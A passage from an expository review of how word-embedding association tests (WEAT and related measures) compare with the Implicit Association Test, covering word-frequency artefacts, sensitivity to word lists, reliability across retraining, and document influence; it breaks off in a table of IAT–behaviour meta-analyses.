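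The regression alone can't establish that the result is an artefact of name frequency. The Black share of the population and the frequency of Black names vary together, so controlling for name frequency might also remove a real relation between an area's racial make-up and how its residents write. Showing an artefact requires separate evidence that frequency alone can change the scores.

Van Loon and colleagues cite *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2021), which covers 3,757 American first names. In the language model BERT, the rarer names of minority groups were less pleasant, with a rank correlation of 0.492 between frequency and pleasantness when the word list had 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words. With a second list, which had eight of each, the correlation was −0.021. Across three other models, it ranged from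 −0.139 to 0.229. Rare and common names also differ in who bears them and what people write about them, so even the 0.492 correlation doesn't isolate the effect of frequency.

A controlled test has to vary word frequency independently of meaning. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics Based on Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) did this by shuffling all the words of the English Wikipedia into random order. Each word still occurs as often as before, but "nurse" now appears near "she" only as often as chance predicts. An embedding trained on this text contains no real associations, so any pattern in the gender scores must come from frequency.

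The team used the same male and female words as Lewis and Lupyan and averaged the scores over five shuffled versions. Frequent words scored as male with both word2vec and GloVe, and the effect was large for words that occur more than about 10,000 times. With GloVe, rare words scored as female. This is probably because "he" appears 11.8 million times in Wikipedia and "she" only 3.5 million, so common words end up closer to the more common pronoun.

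They also tried a measure based directly on counts:

score of x = log( P(x | female words) ÷ P(x | male words) )

Here P(x | female words) is the probability of finding word x near a female word. The ratio compares rates, so the greater number of male words cancels out. In the shuffled text, this score was roughly the same at every frequency, with a slight lean towards male. Its drawback is that it covers only words that occur together.

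*Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings and Its Impact on Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2022) also reports a companion experiment in which the team left the text in order and deleted random sentences containing "he". This made "he" rarer without systematically changing its contexts. As its count fell from about 12 million to 10,000, the GloVe bias scores of some words changed sign, and "war" and "battle" could score as more female than "hostess". Scores also shifted when the team varied the frequency of "European" relative to "African", and of "poor" relative to "rich".

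These experiments show that frequency can distort scores by itself. But they do not test names against pleasant and unpleasant words, and the Twitter study used a different version of word2vec. Shuffling each area's tweets and running the WEAT again would directly test Van Loon and colleagues' explanation.

### Whether word frequency affects the country results

Van Loon and colleagues mention Lewis and Lupyan's study as an example of work that the problem could affect. Lewis and Lupyan controlled for income and age, but not for word frequency. Frequency could produce their correlation only if the gaps in frequency between male and female words and between career and family words varied with the IAT averages across languages.

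This is possible, but there are reasons to expect a smaller problem than in the Twitter data. Lewis and Lupyan used ordinary words such as "woman" and "daughter", which are common in every language and don't become rare where a group is small. The WEAT also cancels out any distortion that shifts both sets of words equally. In the experiment with "he", Valentini and colleagues found that fastText, the algorithm behind the country scores, shifted words of every frequency in the same direction, whereas GloVe moved common and rare words in opposite directions. But this may not protect the country scores, because fastText behaved differently when they made "she" rare instead, and they could not explain why.

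Grammar may affect the score as much as frequency does. In Finnish, Turkish and Indonesian, one word means both "he" and "she". The list has eight male and eight female words, and three of each are pronouns, so in such languages up to three male-female pairs would have identical vectors. This makes the two sets more similar and can lower the score even if people writing in these languages hold the same stereotypes as people writing in others.

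Researchers could check for both problems by choosing male and female words of similar frequency, as Valentini and colleagues recommend, and by leaving out pronouns. They could also shuffle the text in each language to see how much of the ranking remains when only word frequency is preserved. If the shuffled scores still correlated at about 0.5 with the IAT, the original result would be an artefact of word frequency.

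### From places to persons

Even a sound correlation between countries would not show that individuals who encounter more stereotyped language have stronger stereotypes. In a press release from Carnegie Mellon University, Lewis said the results suggest that "if you speak a language that is really biased" you are more likely to have the gender stereotype. But the study has no data on which language any participant spoke, and it uses only one average per language.

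The country averages also leave out most of the variation between people. The standard deviation of individual D scores was 0.35 among women and 0.37 among men, while that of the adjusted country averages was 0.03. The variance between countries is therefore less than 1 per cent of the variance between people, and a correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the between-country variance.

Between individuals, age had a correlation of only 0.06 with the D score, but between countries, median age had a correlation of 0.64 with the average D score. Inferring the individual correlation from the national one would greatly overestimate how much a person's age matters. The correlation between average IAT scores and average stated warmth across the American cities was also high, at 0.89. Averaging over thousands of people cancels the noise in individual scores, and differences in the make-up of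 the population can move both averages in the same direction.

Charlesworth and Cunningham found that Americans' implicit attitudes also correlate with text in most of the other languages they tested, so the text may not have to be in a person's own language. In *New research finds biases encoded in language across cultures and history* (2024), a press summary of that study, Charlesworth suggests that social and cultural factors might explain why some languages did not show the correlation.

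Lewis and Lupyan acknowledge that their data can't show whether language shapes people's associations, people's associations shape language, or something else shapes both. To find out, they suggest following language and IAT scores over time to see which changes first, testing bilingual people in each of their languages, and changing the associations in what participants read and then measuring their responses.

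## How the choice of attribute words changes the score

In their 2017 study, Caliskan and colleagues scored the names from the résumé experiment twice in each embedding, once with the 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words of the 1998 IAT and once with eight of each from the later website version. The names stayed the same within each embedding, so any change in d comes from the attribute words.

| Embedding | Names per group | d, 25 words per set | d, 8 words per set |
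|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 16 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| word2vec | 18 | 1.24 | 0.72 |

All four effects are statistically significant and in the same direction, but the shorter lists reduce d by 15 per cent in GloVe and by 42 per cent in word2vec. By the usual conventions, the word2vec effect drops from large to medium.

The lists differ in content as well as length. Six of the eight pleasant words on the short list, such as "love" and "happy", are also on the long one, but only one of the unpleasant words is ("evil"). The short list's unpleasant words are mostly general terms of dislike, such as "awful", "horrible" and "nasty", while the long list has particular misfortunes, including "jail", "poverty", "divorce" and "murder". If American text mentions Black people more often than White people in connection with jail or poverty, scores from the long list will reflect those topics as well as unpleasantness.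 Length alone could also explain the difference in d, because averaging over more words reduces the noise in each name's score, which increases d. The published results can't separate the two explanations.

### Vector length and word frequency

A more basic objection is that the cosine formula can show an association where the text contains none. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) derives this from how embedding algorithms work. GloVe and the usual version of word2vec in effect compress a large table, M, of co-occurrence statistics for every pair of words. Each word gets two vectors, a word vector and a context vector, which represents it as a neighbour of other words. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, and it is the numerator of the cosine formula. The algorithm adjusts the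 vectors until the inner product of word w's word vector and word x's context vector comes close to the table entry M(w, x).

Ethayarajh and colleagues call a word w unbiased with respect to a pair of attribute words, x and y, if M(w, x) = M(w, y). "Door", for example, is unbiased with respect to "male" and "female" if its co-occurrence statistic is the same for both. If the vectors reproduce the table exactly, and the context vectors are just multiples of the word vectors, this condition becomes

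w · x = w · y

where the dot stands for the inner product. With one attribute word on each side, the association score is

s(w) = (1 ÷ ‖w‖) × ( w · x ÷ ‖x‖ − w · y ÷ ‖y‖ )

Equal inner products therefore give a score of zero only if x and y have vectors of the same length, or if both inner products are zero. Earlier theoretical and empirical work had found that length depends on frequency:

‖x‖² = α₁ log p(x) + α₂

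Here p(x) is the probability that a word in the text is x, and α₁ and α₂ are constants. So an unbiased word normally scores zero only if the two attribute words are equally common.

Suppose a word w has a vector of length 4 and an inner product of 2 with each of the attribute words x and y, whose vectors have lengths 4 and 5. The cosines are 2 ÷ 16 = 0.125 for x and 2 ÷ 20 = 0.10 for y, so w scores 0.025 towards x, although it is equally associated with both in the text.

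A WEAT would cancel this error if it were the same for every target word. But the error is proportional to w · x ÷ ‖w‖, so it is larger for words more closely related to the attribute words in general. If the attributes are "man" and "woman", the error could be larger for a list of occupations than for a list of furniture.

Ethayarajh and colleagues say the problem often goes unnoticed for gender because words such as "man" and "woman" are about equally frequent. But Valentini and colleagues counted more than three uses of the pronoun "he" for every "she" in Wikipedia. Pleasant and unpleasant words don't come in natural pairs, so there is no reason to expect their frequencies to be equal.

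The proof needs four assumptions:

- The vectors reproduce the co-occurrence table without error.
- The context vectors are proportional to the word vectors.
- The squared length of a vector is a linear function of the logarithm of the word's frequency.
- Each attribute set contains a single word.

Ethayarajh and colleagues' own experiment shows that the assumption of error-free vectors fails for the words that matter most in bias studies. They compared the strength of gender associations in the text of Wikipedia with their strength in word2vec vectors trained on it. The average was almost the same for 200 randomly chosen words, at 0.125 in the text and 0.119 in the vectors, but it rose from 0.253 to 0.450 for 68 stereotyped words. "Nurse" went from −0.190 to −1.047, where negative means female, and "architect" went from female, at −0.063, to male, at 0.162. They attribute the increase to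 the neighbours that stereotyped words share with gender words.

The proof shows how the cosine score can go wrong, but not how large the error is in a real embedding. The claim that the WEAT "systematically overestimates" bias also seems too strong. Unequal vector lengths can create an association that isn't in the text, but they could just as well hide a real one.

### Reversing a result with chosen words

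Ethayarajh and colleagues also showed that the test is easy to manipulate. They ran WEATs with one word in each set and changed only the attribute words. A positive d means the first target lies closer to the first attribute word than the second target does.

| Target words | Attribute words | Test statistic | d | p | Their verdict on the first target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| door, curtain | masculine, feminine | 0.021 | 2.0 | 0.0 | more male |
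| door, curtain | girlish, boyish | −0.042 | −2.0 | 0.5 | inconclusive |
| door, curtain | woman, man | 0.071 | 2.0 | 0.0 | more female |
| dog, cat | masculine, feminine | 0.063 | 2.0 | 0.0 | more male |
| dog, cat | actress, actor | −0.075 | −2.0 | 0.5 | inconclusive |
| dog, cat | womanly, manly | 0.001 | 2.0 | 0.0 | more female |

The large effect sizes (d) don't show how strong the association is. With two target words, the standard deviation of the scores is exactly half the difference between the two scores, so d is always 2 or −2, even when the test statistic is 0.001.

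The p-values are no better, because with only two possible splits the strict formula gives either 0 or 0.5. Counting the real split as well would turn the zeros, which Ethayarajh and colleagues describe as highly significant, into 0.5. The "inconclusive" rows got that label only because of the order in which the words were listed. "Door" was closer to "boyish" than "curtain" was, which agrees with the first row, and listing "boyish" first would have produced another p of 0.

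Since the 2017 tests had at least six target words and seven attribute words in each set, the table provides little direct evidence about them. It does show that replacing attribute words with near-synonyms can reverse a result. "Door" scores as more male than "curtain" when the attribute words are "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female when they are "man" and "woman".

### The inner-product measure

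In place of the WEAT, Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed the relational inner product association, or RIPA. For a single pair of attribute words, the score of w is

β(w) = w · (x − y) ÷ ‖x − y‖

This formula doesn't divide by the lengths of x and y separately, so under the assumptions of the proof an unbiased word scores exactly zero. For word2vec, the same assumptions turn the score into a statement about the text:

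β(w) = c × log( p(w | x) ÷ p(w | y) )

Here p(w | x) is the probability of finding w near x, and c depends on the embedding and the pair of attribute words but not on w. The score is thus a multiple of the kind of ratio that Valentini and colleagues later calculated directly from counts. The measure has no significance test. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that an association is more trustworthy the more often the words occur together in the training text, but that frequency can't be determined from the vectors alone.

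Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, measured gender bias for 320 professions in the Google News vectors. Defining gender by "king" and "queen" instead of "man" and "woman" reversed the direction of the measured bias for 91 of them, or 28 per cent. They had expected the change to make a negligible difference.

In Bommasani and Liang's comparison, the measure also agreed far less with labour statistics than the 2017 measure did. They used the version for several word pairs, which relies on principal components, so the measure might still do better with one well-chosen pair. But its sounder derivation did not by itself bring the scores closer to outside data.

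### Averages, pairs and principal components

All these measures score a word by its position on an axis between two attributes, but researchers build the axis in several ways. The WEAT and the measure from Garg and colleagues both average the words at each end.

Other researchers subtract within matched pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son". Averaging these differences gives the same axis as subtracting the two averages:

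mean of (xᵢ − yᵢ) = mean of xᵢ − mean of yᵢ

The matching therefore makes no difference as long as the researcher averages.

How the gendered words are paired matters for principal component analysis. In well-matched pairs, the differences between the two words' vectors share little except gender, so the main direction is likely to be gender. If "she" is paired with "father" and "daughter" with "he", the differences also contain the contrast between pronouns and family words, and that contrast may become the main direction instead.

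In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) tested the effect of shuffling gender word pairs, using 7.2 million words from the *New York Times*. With the pairs in their original order, one component dominated. One end of it had "herself", "she" and "pregnant". The other had "himself" and "his", but also "baseball", "pitching" and the surname of the pitcher Noah Syndergaard, because the articles came from the spring of 2016. After they shuffled the pairs, no component dominated, and "son", "father", "mother" and "aunt" all appeared at the same end.

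Pairs for social class, such as "richest" and "poorest", gave the opposite result. The shuffled pairs produced a component that accounted for more of the variation than the component from the intended pairs. A dominant component therefore does not guarantee that the axis measures what the researcher intended. This may partly explain why the measures based on principal components agreed so poorly with the 2010 labour statistics.

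### Swapping one gender pair for another

Zhang and colleagues classified the 320 professions as male or female using each of ten gender pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues had introduced, such as "she" and "he" or "gal" and "guy". They measured agreement between the pairs with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They also counted how often changing the pair moved a profession's score by more than one standard deviation of the scores of ordinary words.

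| Measure | Agreement across ten pairs (kappa) | Changes of more than one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Association score | 0.45 | 69% |
| Inner-product measure | 0.42 | 66% |
| Neighbourhood measure | 0.29 | 71% |

The neighbourhood measure, from Gonen and Goldberg, takes the 100 nearest words from a list of neutral terms and subtracts the share that lean male from the share that lean female. With the association score and the inner-product measure, only about a quarter of the professions leaned the same way under all ten word pairs. These two measures agreed at 0.83 when they used the same pair, so the choice of words mattered more than the choice between the two formulas.

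Small changes in spelling also affected the score. With "she" and "he", the association score classified "surgeon" as male and "surgeons" as female. Capitalising "gal" and "guy" produced classifications that hardly agreed with those from the lower-case pair (agreement of 0.03), perhaps because "Gal" and "Guy" are also names.

These results are a bigger problem for some uses of the scores than for others. If changing the word pair shifts every profession's score equally towards the male side, some professions' labels change, but the correlation with labour statistics does not. Zhang and colleagues didn't report how similar the professions' rankings were across the ten pairs. They also used one word at each end, whereas the 2017 study used eight, and averaging eight words should cancel out some of their individual peculiarities.

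They tested the pairs against two lists of words with known answers. One list had 26 animal names that specify a sex, such as "hen" and "rooster". The other had 58 words for traits that the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a 1974 questionnaire, treats as desirable in men or in women, such as "assertive" and "compassionate". The figures below are kappas for the association score.

| Pair | Animals | Traits |
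|---|---|---|
| she, he | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| woman, man | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| mother, father | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| mary, john | 0.54 | −0.03 |
| female, male | 0.08 | 0.01 |

"Female" and "male" were almost useless for both lists, although they seem to define the axis most directly. "Mother" and "father" did best on the traits, perhaps because people often mention tenderness and authority when they write about families. The stereotypes are half a century old, so a low score for traits may partly mean that writers no longer follow them. That can't explain low scores for words like "hen" and "rooster", which are gendered by definition.

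### Larger lists

If individual words give erratic scores, longer lists should help. In *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018) replaced the short attribute lists of 2017 with whole categories from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a set of word lists that psychologists use to analyse text. For example, they replaced the "career" list with the LIWC category for work, and the "pleasant" list with positive emotion. They averaged each category's vectors and measured the cosine between each target and that average, using GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and newswire text.

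The associations were in the same direction as in the 2017 results. European-American names were closer to positive emotion than African-American names were, though both groups were closer to positive than to negative emotion. Mathematics and science were closer to male words and the arts to female words, while men's names were closer to work and women's names to family.

Sutton and colleagues instead enlarged the list of target names. When they replaced the original 16 with names from a website for expectant parents, the career result shrank to minor differences between men's and women's names. The WEAT d of 1.81, the largest in the 2017 table, may therefore depend heavily on names such as John and Amy. However, many names on the website are rare, and the noise in their vectors could hide a real difference.

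Sutton and colleagues also compared gender scores for 62 occupations with British employment statistics. Their paper gives the correlation as 0.57 in one place and 53 per cent in another. Both figures are well below the 0.90 reported in 2017, so a larger, professionally compiled lexicon does not guarantee closer agreement. The 2017 result is only loosely comparable, though, because the occupations, country and embedding differed as well as the attribute words. With vectors trained on the same kind of text as Sutton and colleagues used, Garg and colleagues' measure had reached only 0.29 on American data.

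When Sutton and colleagues removed from every vector the part that lay along the line from "himself" to "herself", the correlation with British employment fell to 0.178, which is not statistically significant. This suggests that a single pair of pronouns can define an axis containing nearly all the information about employment that their lexicon had captured.

### Where the word lists come from

Researchers rarely build their word lists from scratch. Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers took words from the text under study, seven reused lists from earlier bias research, and six borrowed from psychology or other social sciences. In five, the researchers chose the words themselves. Three papers used existing dictionaries and lexicons, two used crowd workers, and two used population data such as the census. Some papers used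 several sources.

Every source had its own faults. A crowdsourced list for ugliness included "fat" and "wrinkled", so a study using it would associate older people with ugliness partly because "wrinkled" is on the list. A list for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", which builds in the association with women that a researcher might want to test. Antoniak and Mimno also single out "cancer" in the 2017 list of unpleasant words, since some texts may mention it more often in connection with particular groups.

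To see whether such differences affect conclusions, they imagined a scholar who wants to know whether women are portrayed more negatively in reviews of romance novels or in reviews of history and biography. They took six published lists of female words and measured how close each list was to the average unpleasant word. In the romance reviews, all six lists gave similar results. In the history and biography reviews, the results varied widely, and so some lists showed a clear difference between the genres while others showed none. The lists describe quite different women. One consisted of words such as "nun", "heroine" and "actress", and another included "nanny" and "socialite".

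Two lists can also be too similar to define an axis. Antoniak and Mimno generated artificial pairs of lists and found that the main component explained less of the variation when the lists were more alike (r = −0.67). Among published lists, those for career and family separated well, scoring 0.933 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lists of surnames meant to represent Black and White Americans scored 0.050 because both contained "Harris" and "Robinson".

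A team of students in Amsterdam (van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*) repeated the work without the original code and confirmed most of it, including the effect of shuffling and the disagreement between female lists. The negative link between similarity and explained variation held for Wikipedia and the *New York Times* but was almost absent or slightly positive in the two sets of book reviews, although the original paper reported similar trends across its texts. The separation score fell as similarity rose in all four collections. The general warning about word lists is thus well supported, but the correlation of −0.67 applies to one collection of text.

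### Whether the IAT is equally sensitive

The IAT also needs lists of attribute words, and researchers choose them just as freely. Axt, Feng and Bar-Anan (2021), in *The good and the bad*, looked up the ten most recent studies that had used an evaluative IAT and found that no two had used the same combination of words.

Bhatia and Walasek cite evidence that IAT results hardly depend on the valence words. Axt and colleagues tested this on a very large scale. In their first study, the Project Implicit website drew eight positive and eight negative words at random from a pool of 64 for each participant. They report 252,670 participants for this study, though the abstract mentions only "over 60,000" for the whole paper. Across ten IATs, on topics such as race, age, religion and weight, they compared results with and without each word. The largest average change in d was 0.02, for "selfish". Effects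 on internal consistency and agreement with self-reports were just as small.

A bad word could go unnoticed in a random draw of mostly good ones, so the second study put the 16 words with the best results into one test and the 16 with the worst into another. In 16,783 IATs on seven topics, the two versions did not differ reliably in internal consistency or in their correlation with stated attitudes. The only reliable difference was in the race IAT, where the gap between Black and White participants was 1.06 standard deviations with the better words and 0.59 with the worse ones (p = 0.008). Chance alone would produce about one result below 0.05 in 21 comparisons, but this difference is large enough to be worth testing again.

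In the third study, some participants saw only the words "good" and "bad" instead of a varied list. Others saw only the letters Q and Z and were told to pretend that Q meant any good word and Z any bad one. Average internal consistency was 0.81 with varied words and 0.73 in each of the other two conditions. Correlations with stated attitudes fell more sharply. For politics, they were 0.65 with varied words, 0.57 with "good" and "bad", and 0.41 with the letters.

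The IAT worked even with the letters, which suggests that it works with different lists because participants sort by the category labels on the screen. A word only has to be recognisable as good or bad. An embedding test has no labels, so the list alone defines the attribute. A WEAT with Q and Z would measure closeness to those two letters.

IAT scores change much more when the attribute words have a separate connection with one of the targets. Axt and colleagues review several small studies of this effect. In one, participants favoured women more when the positive words fitted a female stereotype ("beautiful") than when they fitted a male one ("independent"). In another, West Germans favoured their own group more when the positive words fitted stereotypes of West Germans and the negative words fitted stereotypes of East Germans.

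Changing the target words can reverse a result. *Implicit and Explicit Measurement of Work-Related Age Attitudes and Age Stereotypes* cites an experiment that replaced fleas with butterflies and roses with nettles. Participants then sorted faster when insects shared a key with pleasant words.

In their 2021 recommendations for the IAT, Greenwald and colleagues advise against attribute words that have an additional link to one target, such as "cancer" in a test of attitudes towards smoking. Four of the 29 experts who evaluated the draft objected that this rule would exclude words that work well. Under the rule, "jail" and "poverty" seem doubtful choices for an IAT or a WEAT on ethnic names.

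On present evidence, the IAT score is less sensitive than the embedding score to which ordinary good and bad words researchers pick, but words that relate to a target in a second way can distort both. The evidence for the IAT's robustness comes only from evaluative tests in English, with words that earlier researchers had selected because people could classify them easily. That robustness may not extend to stereotypes. In one study that Axt and colleagues review, women associated men with power more strongly when the words for weakness were flattering ("delicate") than when they were not ("timid"). A fair comparison would also test an embedding with random draws from the same 64 words.

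### Checking and improving the lists

Since no list is the only correct one, Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, suggest treating it as a sample from all the words that could have served. A researcher can then estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping:

1. Draw words at random from the original list, with repeats allowed, until the new list is as long as the old one.
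2. Recalculate the bias score with the new list.
3. Repeat this many times and report how widely the scores vary.

They applied this to Bolukbasi and colleagues' measure, which averages the strength of gender associations over a list of supposedly neutral words. They used embeddings trained on different sections of the discussion site Reddit. The politics section scored higher than the pictures section, but the difference was small compared with the variation between resampled lists (p > 0.5). The programming section scored higher than politics, and that difference was large compared with the variation (p < 0.001).

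Mirzaev and colleagues found that the number of dimensions in the vectors affected scores more than the choice of word lists did, and that scores shrank as dimensions increased. Comparing texts therefore requires embeddings with the same settings as well as a range of word lists.

Resampling can only use words already on the list, so if every unpleasant word concerns crime, every resampled list will too. Antoniak and Mimno therefore recommend comparing lists from different sources, checking their words for frequency and part of speech, and publishing every list with the reasons for choosing it.

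Researchers can also test a list against human judgements before using it. An axis from pleasant to unpleasant should rank thousands of other words in roughly the same order as people's ratings of their pleasantness (valence norms), and a gender axis should at least separate words such as "hen" and "rooster". Hogenboom (2023) explored a similar check for the IAT in *Implicit association tests*, using participants' own responses to decide whether a word is suitable.

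Only some of these remedies have brought scores closer to outside data. On the 95 IATs that Bhatia and Walasek analysed in 2023, longer valence lists raised R² from 0.13 to 0.20, and using regression to fit the axis to the ratings raised it further. The size of these gains is uncertain, and they apply to attitudes, for which large sets of ratings already exist. For labour statistics, Bommasani and Liang's results favour averaging over using principal components, but they compared formulas, not word lists.

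Matching attribute words for frequency, as Valentini and colleagues recommended in 2023, removes a known source of error, but their shuffled texts can't show whether it improves agreement with people or employment data. Reporting the spread of results across many word lists doesn't change the average agreement, but it shows how much a result depends on particular words. The 2017 correlation of 0.90 has no such spread because it comes from a single pair of lists.

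## Repeatability and prediction of behaviour in both methods

Scores can change even when the word lists stay the same. A person who repeats an IAT usually gets a different D score, and training an embedding twice on the same text produces slightly different vectors. This variation limits how well a score can predict behaviour or anything else.

### One person's IAT score

The IAT is fairly consistent within a single sitting but less so between sittings. *Implicit Social Cognition* (2020), a review of the field by Greenwald and Lai, put its average internal consistency at 0.80, where 1 would be perfect, and the average correlation between two sittings at 0.50. Tiredness or distraction on the day affects all parts of one sitting alike, so it lowers the correlation between sittings but not the internal consistency.

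Self-reports are more stable over time than indirect measures such as the IAT. In *Temporal Stability of Implicit and Explicit Measures*, Gawronski, Morrison and colleagues (2017) tested the same people twice, one or two months apart. The average correlation between the two sessions was 0.54 for the IAT and another indirect measure, and 0.75 for self-report questions on the same topics.

With a test–retest correlation of 0.50, about half of the variance in scores comes from lasting differences between people. The rest comes from the occasion. The usual formula for the typical error of one person's score is

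typical error = standard deviation of scores × √(1 − test–retest correlation)

In the gender–career data that Lewis and Lupyan used, the standard deviation was about 0.36, which gives a measurement error of 0.36 × √0.5, or about 0.25. Someone whose long-run average is 0.40 could therefore score anywhere from −0.1 to 0.9 in one sitting. Project Implicit has used cut-offs of 0.15, 0.35 and 0.65 for slight, moderate and strong associations, so the same person could receive any of these descriptions, or none. The test's developers have advised against using it to pick out individuals likely to discriminate.

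### Group averages and the "bias of crowds"

This noise matters much less for groups, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people. The median country in Lewis and Lupyan's data had 1,145 participants, so the standard error of its average was 0.36 ÷ √1,145, or about 0.01. The standard deviation between countries was 0.03, so most of the variation between their averages was not random error.

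In *The Bias of Crowds*, Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2017) offer another explanation for steady averages. They argue that an IAT score mostly reflects which associations come to mind easily at that moment, and that this depends more on a person's surroundings than on a lasting attitude. Individual scores change as people move between situations, but the average for a city or country stays steady because its inequalities persist. On this view, the average describes the place, and the low test–retest correlation is expected.

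In *Stability and Change in Implicit Bias*, Vuletich and Payne (2019) reanalysed an experiment on 18 university campuses in which nine procedures had briefly lowered students' race IAT scores. After a delay, the campus averages returned to their earlier levels, but individual students' scores fluctuated mostly at random rather than returning to where they had been.

Connor and Evers (2020) replied in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)* that lasting personal attitudes would produce the same pattern if the IAT measured them with a lot of random error. Averaging removes that error whether the stable part of the scores comes from people or places, so stable averages don't show which account is right.

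Testing the same people many times is more informative. If the fluctuations are random, the reliability of an average over k sittings is k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r), where r is the correlation between two sittings. If r is 0.50, the average of four sittings would have a reliability of 0.80. Carpenter, Goedderz and Lai (2022) found that repeating the same IAT gives reliable individual scores. This weakens the claim that people have no stable level of their own, but it doesn't fully settle the dispute, because someone who stays in the same surroundings would also have a steady average.

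Both sides of the dispute support using group averages for comparisons with text, but they disagree about whether such an average describes the participants or the society they live in.

### Retraining an embedding

In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) applied the psychologists' reliability standards to these measures. They used two algorithms, word2vec and GloVe, and three collections of text: Wikipedia articles and the Reddit forums AskScience and AskHistorians. For each combination of algorithm and collection, they trained 32 embeddings that differed only in their random starting numbers. They then scored words using 23 gendered word pairs and the three formulas that Zhang and colleagues had compared.

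Most words had a test–retest reliability above 0.6, whichever formula was used. Rare words were less reliable. With word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia, 0.01 per cent of the 10,000 common words fell below 0.5, compared with 0.1 per cent of the full vocabulary.

These figures are not directly comparable with the IAT's 0.50, which measures whether the same people score high both times. Du and colleagues took one word at a time and checked whether the same gender pairs gave it high scores, and the same pairs low scores, in every embedding. Retraining on the same text is also an easier test than having people take the IAT again, since the writers and their sentences don't change.

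Internal consistency was tested by checking whether the eight words on each of six 2017 word lists, such as mathematics, career and family, behaved alike. Most results reached 0.7, the conventional minimum, so by this standard the lists are roughly as consistent as the IAT. But the figures depended on the text. The mathematics words were consistent in the science forum and much less so in the history forum.

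The third standard, inter-rater consistency, measures how closely the three formulas agree, treating each as a rater. Agreement was generally low for both target words and gender pairs. Du and colleagues suggest that the formulas may measure different aspects of bias, but they also report correlations of 0.84 to 0.92 between the formulas' scores for the target words. This is hard to reconcile with the low agreement, because such high correlations imply that all three formulas rank the words in a fairly similar order.

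The choice between word2vec and GloVe accounted for 18 per cent of the variation in test–retest reliability and 43 per cent of the variation in agreement between formulas. The choice of text accounted for only 1 per cent and 3 per cent, respectively.

### Other algorithms and texts

Even if an algorithm's embeddings give the same score after retraining, they may disagree with embeddings from another algorithm. In *Are We Consistently Biased?*, Lauscher and Glavaš (2019) ran the 2017 tests on several embeddings trained on English Wikipedia. The table shows d for three algorithms. CBOW is a version of word2vec, and asterisks mark results that are not statistically significant.

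| Test | CBOW | GloVe | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasantness | 1.20 | 1.41 | 1.67 |
| Instruments and weapons, pleasantness | 1.38 | 1.45 | 1.55 |
| Men's and women's names, career and family | 1.78 | 1.75 | 1.83 |
| Mathematics and arts, gender | 1.28 | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| European-American and African-American names, pleasantness | −0.28* | 1.16 | −0.09* |

The results of the first four tests hardly depend on the algorithm, but the preference for European-American names appears only with GloVe. Two further tests on ethnic names and the test on young and old people's names showed the same pattern. Caliskan and colleagues had seen these effects shrink when they switched from GloVe to word2vec, but they had also changed the text. Here the text was the same, so the drop can't come only from having fewer articles about the people concerned. Names such as "Jamel" are still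 rare in Wikipedia, and the algorithms may handle rare words differently.

The kind of text also mattered. With GloVe, the career effect was 1.9 in web text, 1.8 in Wikipedia and 1.2 in tweets. The mathematics effect, in the same order, was 1.1, 1.2 and −0.2, and the result for tweets was not significant. Lauscher and Glavaš were surprised to find less bias on social media than in an encyclopaedia. The tweets may contain weaker stereotypes, or too few uses of words like "algebra" and "geometry" to measure them.

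### Removing a few documents

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, developed a way to estimate how much each document contributes to a WEAT score. Retraining the embedding without each of more than a million articles in turn would take far too long, so they approximated how the vectors of the test words would shift if a document were removed. When they removed sets of documents and retrained, the actual changes in the score closely matched the predictions (r² of at least 0.985).

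One study measured how strongly word embeddings link science with men and the arts with women. In 20 years of *New York Times* articles, the average effect size (d) was 1.14, with a standard deviation of 0.12 between embeddings that differed only in their random starting values. Removing the 1,000 most influential articles, 0.07 per cent of the total, reversed the effect. In a collection of 29,344 Simple English Wikipedia articles, removing ten reduced d by 40 per cent.

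Removing articles at random made almost no difference to the WEAT score. Only two of 36 random sets changed it significantly, about as many as chance would produce at the 5 per cent level. A WEAT score is therefore fragile when someone deliberately chooses which articles to remove, but not when articles go missing by accident.

Rare words were again the weak points. Many of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their lists. An obituary of a male astronomer strengthened the measured stereotype, while an article about the obstacles facing women in astronomy weakened it. Both effects fit what the test is meant to measure, but a score for "science" should not depend so heavily on one branch of science.

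Tests on small collections of text can also fail to detect an association. In the Simple English Wikipedia, which has about 17 million words, the test on musical instruments and weapons gave a d of only 0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.21 between random starts. The same word lists gave 1.53 in the 2017 study. This is a problem for research on small communities or past periods, which may have left little more text than that.

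### IAT scores and behaviour

For more than 20 years, psychologists have studied whether people with higher IAT scores behave differently, for example in which products they choose, how far they sit from a Black person or how they rate a job applicant. Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have found successively lower correlations between IAT scores and behaviour.

| Meta-analysis | Behaviour | Evidence | Average correlation with the IAT |
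|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwald and colleagues, 2009 | all topics | 14,900 people | 0.27 |
| Greenwald and colleagues, 2009 | between Black and White people | 32 samples | 0.24 |
| Oswald and colleagues, 2013 | towards ethnic and racial groups | 5,433 people | 0.15 |
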